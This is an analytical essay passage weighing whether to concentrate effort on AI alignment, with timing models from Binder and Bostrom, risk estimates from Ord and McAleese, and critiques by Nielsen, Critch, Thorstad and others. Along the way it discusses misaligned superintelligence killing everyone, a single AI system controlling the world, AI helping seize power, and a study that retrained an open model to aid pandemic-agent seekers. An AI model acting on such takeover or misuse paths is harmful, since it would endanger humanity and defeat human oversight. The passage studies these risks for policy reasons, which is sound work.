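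Merging risks might also make better use of talent. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. An outstanding researcher who can work on only one problem at a time would help protect everyone from all ten risks if they had merged. A common goal might also help funders allocate money. Lizka notes that a broad field makes slower progress if funds go to its parts at random than if they go where they would help most. One set of funders with one aim may find it easier to compare projects than ten sets with different aims.

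Crowding works against merging. If people just put ten existing fields under one name, the new field starts with ten times as much past effort as each of the old ones, so doubling it takes ten times as much new effort. Under logarithmic returns, merging then exactly breaks even in the example. Relying on AI would be different, because past work on vaccines and treaties is mostly not work on alignment. Alignment would start as a small field with a lot depending on it. Ten extra units of effort would multiply a one-unit field elevenfold, or about three and a half doublings. That is better than one doubling in each of ten fields, provided that a doubling in alignment removes at least as large a share of the risk.

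It also assumes that all the effort can move. Cotton-Barratt observes that labour is less flexible than money. A donor can quickly switch from pandemics to alignment, but a virologist may need years of retraining and may never be as good at the new work. If only four of the ten units could move, merging would help only if a halving took less than about four units. The same facts about top performers that support pooling talent make this loss worse, since an exceptional virologist might become an average alignment researcher. This is one reason 80,000 Hours advises large groups to spread out over several problems according to members' comparative strengths.

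Finally, researchers in a merged field might all adopt the same approach. In the earlier case, where each unit halves the risk and a line of research has a 30% chance of being hopeless, putting all ten units into one approach leaves an expected risk of 6%. Suppose instead that the units are split equally between two approaches, which succeed or fail independently and could each reduce the risk alone. Both are then hopeless only 9% of the time, and the expected risk falls to about 2%. Ten separate fields, with their own training and traditions, would probably keep working on different approaches without anyone planning it. In a single field, funders would have to deliberately protect the less fashionable ones.

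## Accepting one dangerous transition to end continuing risks

Whether AI would add less existential risk than it removes depends partly on when people build it. Each year of waiting adds to the total risk of nuclear war, but another year of alignment research may make building a very powerful AI system less dangerous. The comparisons so far leave out this effect of timing because they use a fixed size for each risk.

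### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model for deciding when to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. In the model, humanity faces a background hazard, which is a constant probability *d* per year of being destroyed by something other than AI. A superintelligence built at time *t* has a probability *p*(*t*) of being aligned. An aligned superintelligence permanently ends all existential risk, while a misaligned one kills everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the safe outcome.

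If nobody builds the system, humanity's chance of surviving until time *t* is e^(−*dt*). Building it at time *t* works out only if humanity has survived that long and the system is aligned, so the overall chance of success is

*W*(*t*) = e^(−*dt*) × *p*(*t*).

As people wait, this chance changes at the rate

*W*′(*t*) = e^(−*dt*) × (*p*′(*t*) − *d* × *p*(*t*)).

The first factor is always positive, so waiting helps as long as *p*′(*t*) ÷ *p*(*t*) is greater than *d*. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a 90% probability of alignment, waiting another year is worthwhile if research will raise that probability above 90.09%.

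Now suppose that the risk of misalignment, *q* = 1 − *p*, falls at a constant proportional rate *k*. The probability of alignment then rises at the rate *kq*, and the best time to build is when *kq* = *d*(1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives

*q* = *d* ÷ (*k* + *d*).

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the risk of misalignment falls by 10% a year, the largest misalignment risk worth accepting is about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, people should wait about 39 years for it to fall that far, and their overall chance of success would be about 95%.

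The formula implies that the more tractable alignment is, the weaker the case for building a dangerous system. If the risk of misalignment fell by only 1% a year, the largest risk worth accepting would rise to 9%, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. If it fell by 50% a year, the largest risk worth accepting would be about 0.2%.

There is also a limit to how long it is worth waiting. Building at once succeeds with probability *p*(0), while building after *t* years succeeds with probability at most e^(−*dt*), however good the research. Waiting longer than ln(1/*p*(0)) ÷ *d* years is therefore never worthwhile. This limit is about 690 years if the system has an even chance of being aligned today and the hazard is 0.1% a year. If the hazard never goes away, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so even a very dangerous system would be better than none.

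These results rest on strong assumptions. The model treats every safe outcome as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. It also assumes that aligned AI removes the whole background hazard. If aligned AI would remove only part of that hazard, only that part is a reason to hurry.

### Why safety progress could lead to early deployment

Most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack might reasonably put its own hazard at 1% a year, even if the chance that a war would kill everyone is far smaller. With the same 10% rate of safety progress, that government should accept a transition risk of about 9%. If the risk starts at 50%, it would launch after about 17 years instead of 39. If humanity's hazard is 0.1% a year, launching that early would lower humanity's overall chance of success from 95% to 89%.

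This creates a danger for people who work on alignment. A new safety technique might lower the risk below 9%, the threshold at which the government is willing to launch, but leave it well above 1%, the threshold at which launching makes sense for humanity.

If nothing else changed, the government would launch anyway once the risk had drifted down to 9%, and the technique would just bring the date forward. The technique is harmful if a longer wait would have allowed something better to happen. Suppose that the risk is 15% and that in three years an international agreement will bind everyone to wait until the risk reaches 1%. Without the technique, the risk will still be about 11% when the agreement takes effect, so the government will not have launched. The total risk to humanity, including the background hazard during the long wait, is then a little under 4%. If the technique halves the risk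 to 7.5% today, the government launches immediately, and humanity faces that 7.5% risk.

By the same arithmetic, diplomats have some influence over AI risk. A treaty that cut the hazard the government faces from 1% to 0.1% a year would lower the AI risk it was willing to accept from 9% to 1%. In this respect, work on preventing war and work on alignment complement each other.

### What the risk estimates imply

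How long to wait depends on the size of the background hazard. Ord's *The Precipice* gives the most widely cited figures, which are estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Danger | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
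| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared these figures with a guess about the speed of alignment research. McAleese put the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50%. This is between Ord's 10%, which allows for future safety work, and the 90% or more that seemed possible without any such work. McAleese guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving alignment would take about 50 years.

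By comparison, the state risks in the table (the first five rows) add up to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would lower AI risk by roughly 300 times as much as it raised state risk. McAleese concluded that if state risks were the only other risks, humanity could put off superintelligence for 1,000 years without much danger.

But dangerous new technologies account for most of the background risk. McAleese classed engineered pandemics and the other two large man-made categories as transition risks, and estimated their combined risk this century at about 8%, close to Ord's figure for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little under 0.1% a year, roughly the background hazard in the example above, and about 4% over 50 years. So on McAleese's figures, waiting would still have been far better than accepting a 50% risk in 2022.

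These technologies are also the best argument for developing superintelligence quickly, because if it came first and were aligned, it would help people handle the others. McAleese doubted that developing it first would be worth the lost time for alignment research and preferred what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Delaying AI would then do less harm. The classification of these technologies is debatable, though, because the ability to engineer a pandemic remains once somebody has acquired it. Much of this danger may therefore accumulate like a state risk.

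These sources are now dated, since Ord published in 2020 and McAleese's example of a recent AI system was GPT-3. Newer opinions about AI risk still vary widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives 5% as the low end of AI safety researcher Dalrymple's range, and he thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, regard catastrophe as almost certain. McAleese cites earlier expert surveys that found figures of 18% and 5%, although their questions differed.

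The disagreement affects the length of the wait less than one might expect. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait in the model is about 16 years if a system built now would carry a 5% risk, and about 46 years if it would carry a 95% risk. Newer estimates of the rate of safety progress would be more useful, but McAleese's was a guess and Binder's 10% was an illustration.

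### Bostrom's case for moving fast

Bostrom's 2026 paper argues for less delay because it counts the deaths of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

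In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Successful superintelligence would bring treatments that hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

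The limit is as high as 97% almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. The 97% also assumes that the choice is between launching now and never launching, and that a person's thousandth extra year is worth as much to her as her first. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions later in the paper, and he points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

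Once people can wait for safer systems, the acceptable risk falls sharply. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of death before superintelligence, *m*₁ the chance afterwards and *r* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

With 10% safety progress a year, the acceptable risk is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be about nine years. If people also valued each future year 3% less than the one before, the acceptable risk would fall to about 15%.

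This is Binder's formula with individual deaths in place of extinction. The acceptable risk is 19% instead of 1% because an average person's hazard in Bostrom's model is 2.5% a year, 25 times the background hazard in the earlier example. Ageing is a far greater danger to living people than nuclear war or engineered pandemics, but it is not an existential risk.

Bostrom then allows the speed of safety progress to change. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with their work. He therefore expects a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months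 or a few years before full deployment.

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests could reveal a very dangerous system but would rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the result, because people can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after repeated failures. That works only if whoever controls the launch will act on bad results.

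A pause could backfire. Bostrom worries that work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and that computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards. He also worries that people might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it mattered. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead for safety work, since that pause ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months.

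### Future generations, consent and the proposal to wait until 2040

In this paper, Bostrom says he considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be best for humanity overall if they reduced existential risk.

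In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks these qualifications are not enough. He objects to an analysis that leaves out future people and in some cases recommends launching immediately even at a 95% risk. He regards the restriction to existing people as a way for Bostrom to disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally. He adds that many living people care about what happens after they die, so a calculation based only on the length and quality of their own lives misrepresents even their interests. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

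The first objection rules out using the 97% figure in an argument about existential risk. Someone who dies of old age leaves other people behind, but extinction also prevents every later generation. In the examples above, counting humanity's survival instead of individual lives lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 1%. The objection about consent is harder to build into either model, but it doesn't depend on the numbers. Even if accepting a 1% risk were best for humanity, that alone would not entitle one company or government to make the choice.

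In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay that calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would advance gradually, and AI companies would disclose everything except their models' numerical weights so that outsiders could check their work. Thomas Larsen, one of the essay's six authors, told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

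In Binder's model, a ten-year delay at a 0.1% annual hazard adds only about a 1% chance of human extinction, while 10% safety progress a year would cut a 50% risk of misalignment to 18%. The delay would be much worse for existing people, because about 22% of them would die in the meantime at the death rate Bostrom assumes. Even so, the optimal delay in Bostrom's basic model is about nine years if the risk starts at 50%.

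The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when delay is useful and whether governments can arrange it. If safety research becomes much more productive once AGI exists, slowing down beforehand is a poor use of time. If development is likely to pass through that stage quickly and in secret, an agreement may be the only way to get any pause there. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, acknowledged to Axios that the people the group was advising would probably not listen.

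### Whether the danger would ever end

Accepting a dangerous transition makes sense only if much safer times follow. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) calculates how much safer they would have to be. He supposes that existential risk is 20% a century and that people can cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the risk then returns to 20% and stays there, the effort is worth only a tenth of a century of human life, because another catastrophe will probably come soon.

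The result changes if the dangerous period lasts only two centuries. If risk then falls to 0.01% a century, the same effort is worth about 160 centuries of human life, but if it falls only to 1%, the effort is worth just 1.6. A longer dangerous period also removes most of the value, because humanity is unlikely to survive it. Even with a later risk of 0.01%, the effort is worth about 27 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. Thorstad's condition is therefore that the danger must end soon and risk must then stay very low.

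Thorstad doubts that this will happen. He finds the appeal to growing human wisdom too vague, and he thinks colonies on other planets would offer little protection from engineered pandemics or hostile AI. The remaining reason he examines is economic. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models a society that divides its resources between consumption and safety, where existential risk rises with consumption and falls with safety spending. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they shift resources into safety, and risk first rises and then falls.

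If this is right, the background hazard may eventually shrink without superintelligence, which would make a dangerous transition less attractive. Thorstad replies that the greatest dangers come from technology, not consumption, and that research meant to make people safer can also create dangers. The model also requires societies to spend sensibly on safety, although each country would rather let others pay. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, added that even rich countries may pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest.

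In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) examine how faster progress in technology as a whole affects existential risk. If each level of technology has its own yearly hazard, faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so getting through a dangerous stage in half the time roughly halves its risk. Stagnation is the worst choice, because a constant yearly hazard eventually leads to catastrophe.

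For transition risks, they assume the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time, so the total risk doesn't change. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total risk doubles. This would happen if, say, simultaneous experiments were harder to supervise than successive ones. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes their December 2025 version as concluding that the growth rate that minimizes total risk may be limited, but is above zero if there is any state risk.

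This is weaker support for speeding up AI than it may appear, because their result concerns technology in general, including technologies that make people safer. They also show that faster progress can increase total risk if safety policy improves with the passage of time instead of keeping up with technology. Alignment could be like this if its main ideas need years of thought and criticism that extra computing power can't replace.

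Thorstad deliberately leaves out of his paper the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period. If he is right about the other ways it could end, a great deal depends on this one. The research organisation Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the argument for AI may need, including that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. It considers a low credence in the whole set reasonable. But it was examining the very ambitious claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else, and some of the premises are about ethics or the value of the distant future. Someone who only wants to know whether AI would make humanity safer needs fewer premises, though it is hard to do without the one about keeping risks solved.

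### Advisers that can fail later

Each new generation of AI advisers could fail in its own way, but in Binder's model people have to get alignment right only once.

Suppose a constant existential hazard of *c* a year remains after a successful transition. Humanity can then no longer expect to survive forever, so the sensible aim is to maximise its expected lifespan, which is a further 1/*c* years once the transition succeeds. Bostrom's formula then applies to humanity as a whole, and the largest risk worth accepting is (*d* − *c*) ÷ (*d* + *k*), or 1 − *c*/*d* if the only alternative is never to build the system. The table uses a background hazard (*d*) of 0.1% a year before the transition.

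| Yearly hazard after the transition | Largest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Largest acceptable risk if waiting lowers it by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Almost 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.09% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Even a small continuing hazard can therefore cancel the whole benefit of the transition. If companies replaced the advisers every five years, and each new generation had a 0.5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the hazard would average 0.1% a year. Even with every other danger gone, humanity would have taken the risk of the transition and be no safer than before. Reaching the 0.01% a century in Thorstad's most favourable case would require each generation's chance of catastrophe to be about 1 in 200,000.

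Most failures would presumably be less serious than that. An adviser that gave bad advice about one epidemic could do great harm without threatening humanity's survival, and people could replace it. *c* includes only failures from which nobody could recover.

The total risk also depends on whether the hazard stays constant. If the first generation had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and each later generation were half as dangerous as the one before, the chances would add up to only 1% over the whole future. Trustworthy advisers might help achieve this by checking the designs of their successors. But they could also pass on a flaw they shared with those successors, and then the hazard would not keep halving.

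## Which risks aligned AI would remove and which it would leave

The case for concentration depends on the assumption that trustworthy AI would remove most of the existential risk from other sources. The fraction it would remove is its coverage, *c*. If *c* is 1, AI would remove all of that risk; if 0, it would remove none; and if negative, it would add to the risk.

Let *R* be the background risk without any help from AI, and let *a* be the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe because it is not trustworthy. Humanity has to survive both AI and whatever AI leaves of the background risk. If the two are independent, the total risk is

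*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)*R*.

A catastrophe that people deliberately cause with an obedient AI system counts here as background risk, because the system did what its user intended. The table uses a background risk (*R*) of 20%. The last column, *cR* ÷ (1 − (1 − *c*)*R*), gives the largest AI risk at which humanity is no worse off than it would be without AI.

| Coverage | Background risk that remains | Total risk if AI risk is 5% | Largest AI risk worth accepting |
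|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 6.9% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 12.6% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 18.3% | 7% |
| 0 | 20% | 24% | 0% |
| −0.3 | 26% | 29.7% | None |

With a coverage of 0.3, humanity would accept a 5% risk from AI and end up less than two percentage points safer. If AI carries a 5% risk whether or not societies rely on it, refusing its help would not avoid that risk, so the limits are somewhat higher, at about 22% for a coverage of 0.9 and 12% for a coverage of 0.3.

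Coverage is an average across dangers, weighted by the size of each risk. On Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics make up about 37% of the background risk and nuclear war about 1%. Almost all the rest, about 59%, comes from "other" and "unforeseen" man-made risks. An AI system that removed only nine-tenths of the risk from engineered pandemics would have a coverage of about 0.33. To reach 0.9, it would also have to deal with dangers that nobody has described yet.

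### Engineered pandemics

Much of what Shulman says about advice and COVID-19 would apply to an engineered virus. An adviser could also warn researchers off dangerous work. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reports that many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They stopped because they came to understand the danger, which a good adviser might have explained years earlier.

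Advice of this kind doesn't help against people who want a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, predicted an apocalypse, and its leaders then tried to bring one about. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands, far fewer than its leaders intended, but better technical advice would have made the group more dangerous.

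Suppose half the risk of an engineered pandemic comes from accidents and poor judgement, and half from people who would release a pathogen on purpose. If AI removes 80% of the accidental risk and leaves the deliberate risk unchanged, its coverage of engineered pandemics is 0.4. If it instead doubles the deliberate risk while removing the same share of accidental risk, the total risk rises to 110% of its original level, and coverage is −0.1.

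Much therefore depends on whether AI systems refuse to help such people. Companies have had some success in training their chatbots to refuse, but Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others retrained an openly available model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

Governments would also have to turn good advice into vaccines, ventilation and stockpiles. Defending against a danger can be expensive even when the danger costs nothing to create, as with fire. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. People had already had millennia to develop that protection.

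### Nuclear war

Advice could help most with wars that start from a misjudgement. A government might overestimate its chance of winning or mistake a military exercise for an attack, and an adviser it trusted could correct the error. Human experts can be badly wrong about new weapons. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

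But two governments can go to war even when both understand the situation perfectly. A declining power may attack a rising one, though both know a compromise would be better than a war, because it expects its rival to break the agreement once the rival is stronger. An AI adviser could explain this problem to both sides without being able to solve it. It might design a treaty that each side could verify, but somebody would still have to enforce the treaty ten years later.

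Governments have also arranged for some decisions to be made without advice. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

The number of people who need good advice could also grow. Fewer than ten states have nuclear weapons today. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a bomb-making method so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen thinks such bombs may not have been made so far because fissile material is hard to get. If new technology removed that obstacle, he would expect thousands of rogue groups to have nuclear weapons and some of them to use one.

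Eliminating the risk of nuclear war would directly add only about 0.01 to coverage on Ord's figures. Preventing great-power war altogether would add much more, perhaps 0.1, because such wars make other dangers worse.

### Misuse and the power that AI confers

Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental danger is the power AI gives to whoever uses it, whether or not any system ever escapes human control. He begins by observing that deep knowledge of nature has good and bad uses that are very hard to separate. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine, materials and computing, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons.

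A superintelligence would speed up discovery in general, so it might uncover what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easy-to-use technology that could kill most or all of humanity. The idea comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which also covers expensive technologies. Whether such a recipe exists depends on physics and biology, so alignment work cannot change it.

An aligned AI system could refuse to reveal the recipe, but armies, criminals and idealists who think AI should answer any question might build others that would. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that safeguards would have to hold for every superintelligent system anyone ever builds, which seems to require surveillance of everyone. He also expects unrestricted systems to be easier to make than restricted ones, because a system's understanding of nature can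 be tested against nature, whereas people have to argue about what a system should refuse to tell them.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies would prevent misuse in other ways, with AI's help. Governments could control the equipment that makes DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences and watch for groups like Aum Shinrikyo. Nielsen agrees that people have handled thousands of technologies by fixing problems as they arose, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. But he worries that AI will eventually create dangers faster than institutions can adapt, and that some weapons may have no good defence. He acknowledges that people in 5000 BCE would probably have predicted ruin if someone had told them how much destructive power individuals would one day have. They would have been wrong, because law and government also improved.

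Nielsen's argument depends heavily on whether a recipe for ruin exists, which he admits he cannot prove. It also depends on how long only responsible governments would have the best systems. If powerful AI stayed expensive for ten years, those governments could use it to build defences before cheap copies spread. If copies spread within months, coverage might be high at first and then collapse. Nielsen expects the cost to fall quickly because AI consists mostly of ideas, which are much harder to keep from spreading than enriched uranium.

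### Whether alignment research brings the danger closer

Nielsen also argues that much alignment research increases existential risk. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Users could easily get Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, to say offensive things. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful systems.

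In 2023, Nielsen called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He compared it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random. He was torn then about whether people should do such work, but by 2025 he was advising most people to do something else. He argued that companies will pay for alignment because it improves their products, but have little reason to pay to stop the spread of dangerous technologies.

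David Krueger makes a similar point in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, using the term "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but companies want to deploy a better-aligned one because it is useful, even though it is not yet trustworthy. Krueger imagines a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The developer's own risk of death is tiny, but with about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

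Earlier deployment could cancel the benefit of alignment research. Suppose the research cuts the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, but AI arrives so much sooner that institutions are unprepared, and aligned AI removes only 30% of the background risk instead of 60%. If the background risk is 20%, the total risk rises from 17.2% to 18.3%.

The figures are invented, and somebody else might have developed RLHF a year or two later. The effect also depends on how companies decide when to release a system. If they release it as soon as it reaches a fixed standard of reliability, better alignment mainly makes the release earlier, as with the government that launches at a 9% risk. If they weigh reliability against cost and speed, they will probably use some of the improvement to make the system safer.

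### Seizure of power

An AI system that does exactly what a dictator wants is aligned with the dictator. Rulers have always needed soldiers, tax collectors and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did these jobs would weaken that check on power, and the better aligned they were with the ruler, the more they would weaken it. At worst, this could lead to the inescapable world regime that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

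Good advice could help people resist. Legislators could find out early that a general or a company was gaining too much control, and they could require military AI systems to put the law above any commander's orders. Nielsen suggests studying why the United States has never had a military coup, despite its powerful armed forces. But such protections must be in place before AI systems replace soldiers, and the people best able to introduce them may be the ones whose power they would limit.

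Preventing a seizure of power can also conflict with preventing misuse. If one organisation controlled all superintelligent AI, it could keep the technology from terrorists and rival armies, but nobody could restrain the organisation. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised the possibility that a single AI system will end up controlling the world, and argued that alignment would then be the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies would supply it anyway.

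Byrnes seems to be right about his own example, because nobody outside the system could correct a mistake in its aims. This would be the most extreme form of concentration. The system might remove nearly all the risk from war and terrorism, but everything would depend on that one system's aims or on who controlled it.

### Conflict between people with aligned AI

Many people and states could have aligned AI systems and still have conflicting aims. Andrew Critch made this a central point in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He distinguishes alignment from existential safety, or preventing AI technology from posing risks comparable to human extinction. Alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, which Critch thinks is inadequate for a world with many of both.

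Suppose ten companies each have an honest and competent AI adviser. A company that skips a safety check saves $3 million but costs each of the ten companies, including itself, $1 million. Every adviser correctly reports that skipping the check would leave its own company $2 million better off, whatever the others do. If all ten skip it, each saves $3 million but loses $10 million. Rival states deciding how carefully to test new weapons could be in much the same position.

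The advisers could also propose, for example, an agreement that would save each company $7 million. The companies would need a way to enforce it, such as the courts, but no court can reliably enforce agreements between great powers.

The more times AI systems perform an operation, the harder it is to ensure that every instance is safe. Critch calculates that if they perform it a million times, each instance must on average be 99.99994% certain to be safe for there to be even a 55% chance that all of them are.

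Critch expects companies that can align powerful AI with individual users to sell it widely. Society would then become too fast and complicated for people to follow, so other algorithms would have to monitor it, and he does not think current law is ready for that. He scored research areas by how much they help existential safety, calling his scores entirely subjective. Research on learning users' preferences got 1 out of 10, while computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can make decisions for a group, got 7. Like Nielsen, he thinks progress on alignment hastens deployment, and he adds that this leaves less time to negotiate treaties.

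One reply is that sufficiently good advice would solve these problems too. If an AI system understood institutions better than any political scientist, people could ask it how to reform them. Critch calls leaving such questions to future AI systems "a terrible idea", because people would be less able to judge whether the answers were reasonable. A legislator who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker has the same difficulty judging the answer.

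The reply is still partly right. An aligned system could help draft treaties or find flaws in a proposed law, and people can get help with a decision without handing it over. But the value of this help depends on what people have already worked out for themselves. If everyone who studies institutions switched to alignment in the hope that AI would deal with the remaining risks, AI would probably deal with fewer of them. Critch (2024) makes the more general claim in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

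### Bad values and the question of whom AI serves

Humanity could also lose most of its potential by permanently adopting bad values. Whether alignment would prevent this depends on what the AI is aligned to. A system aligned to tasks does the job its user sets, such as writing a letter. One aligned to human values acts on what people now believe is right. One aligned to idealised values acts on what they would believe was right if they knew more and had thought longer.

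Companies mostly align AI to tasks, because customers pay for them and people can easily judge whether a task like writing a letter was done well. It is much harder to judge whether an AI system has made society more just. A system aligned to tasks would help a society pursue whatever values it already had, so it would offer little protection against bad ones. Aligning AI to current values could make bad values harder to change. If medieval Europeans had built a powerful AI system to enforce their values forever, people might still be executing heretics. Idealised values would be a better target, but nobody knows how to train a system to follow them.

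An AI adviser could help a society that wanted to reconsider its values, perhaps by pointing out inconsistencies or victims it had overlooked. But a ruler certain of his own virtue would not ask for that help, and an AI system persuasive enough to talk people out of bad values could also talk them out of good ones.

In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is too early to argue about which goal an AI system should have, because nobody can yet give one any particular goal. They would love to be able to choose. They also think starting with that question is dangerous, because it makes superintelligence look like a prize for whoever builds it first and encourages countries to race. They advise world leaders to halt development on the grounds that it would kill everyone, an outcome people can oppose without agreeing on anything else.

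Yudkowsky and Soares offer an answer for later, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would look for wishes that people would share if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. The proposal would include all living humans, mainly because that is the most obvious choice for people who disagree about everything else.

Whether to postpone the question depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose the risk from AI is 95% and the background risk is 20%. Raising coverage, the share of background risk that aligned AI would remove, from 0.3 to 0.9 then lowers the total risk only from 95.7% to 95.1%. If the risk from AI is 5%, the same improvement lowers the total by more than 11 percentage points. People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably leave the question for later, but people who expect alignment to go well have good reason to ask it now. Both groups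 should worry about a race to build AI, since anyone who thinks the winner will choose humanity's values has a strong motive to neglect safety.

### Harms that accumulate

People discussing existential risk from AI usually imagine a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive kind and contrasts it with an accumulative kind, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until another shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

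Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small fault in one AI system can spread to others that depend on it and grow as they build on its errors, until the whole network passes a threshold and changes abruptly. The economy, politics and the military are connected in similar ways. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

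Alignment with individual users would prevent little of this. A propagandist's aligned AI system would write the propaganda he asked for, and an employer's would do the work her staff used to do. An AI system advising the government might detect that separate problems were making each other worse. But many people would have to act on the warning, and if fakes were everywhere, the public might be unable to tell a trustworthy adviser from an imitation.

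The least convincing step in the scenario is the one from serious decline to permanent collapse. Societies often recover from disasters, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. She does not estimate the probability of such a collapse. Accumulating harms could still add to existential risk without causing a collapse, for example by leaving governments less able to stop a pandemic. Suppose these harms raised the background risk from 20% to 30%, and AI advice then reduced it by three-tenths, to 21%. With a further 5% risk from AI itself, the total would be about 25%, compared with 20% without AI.

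## When safeguards fail together

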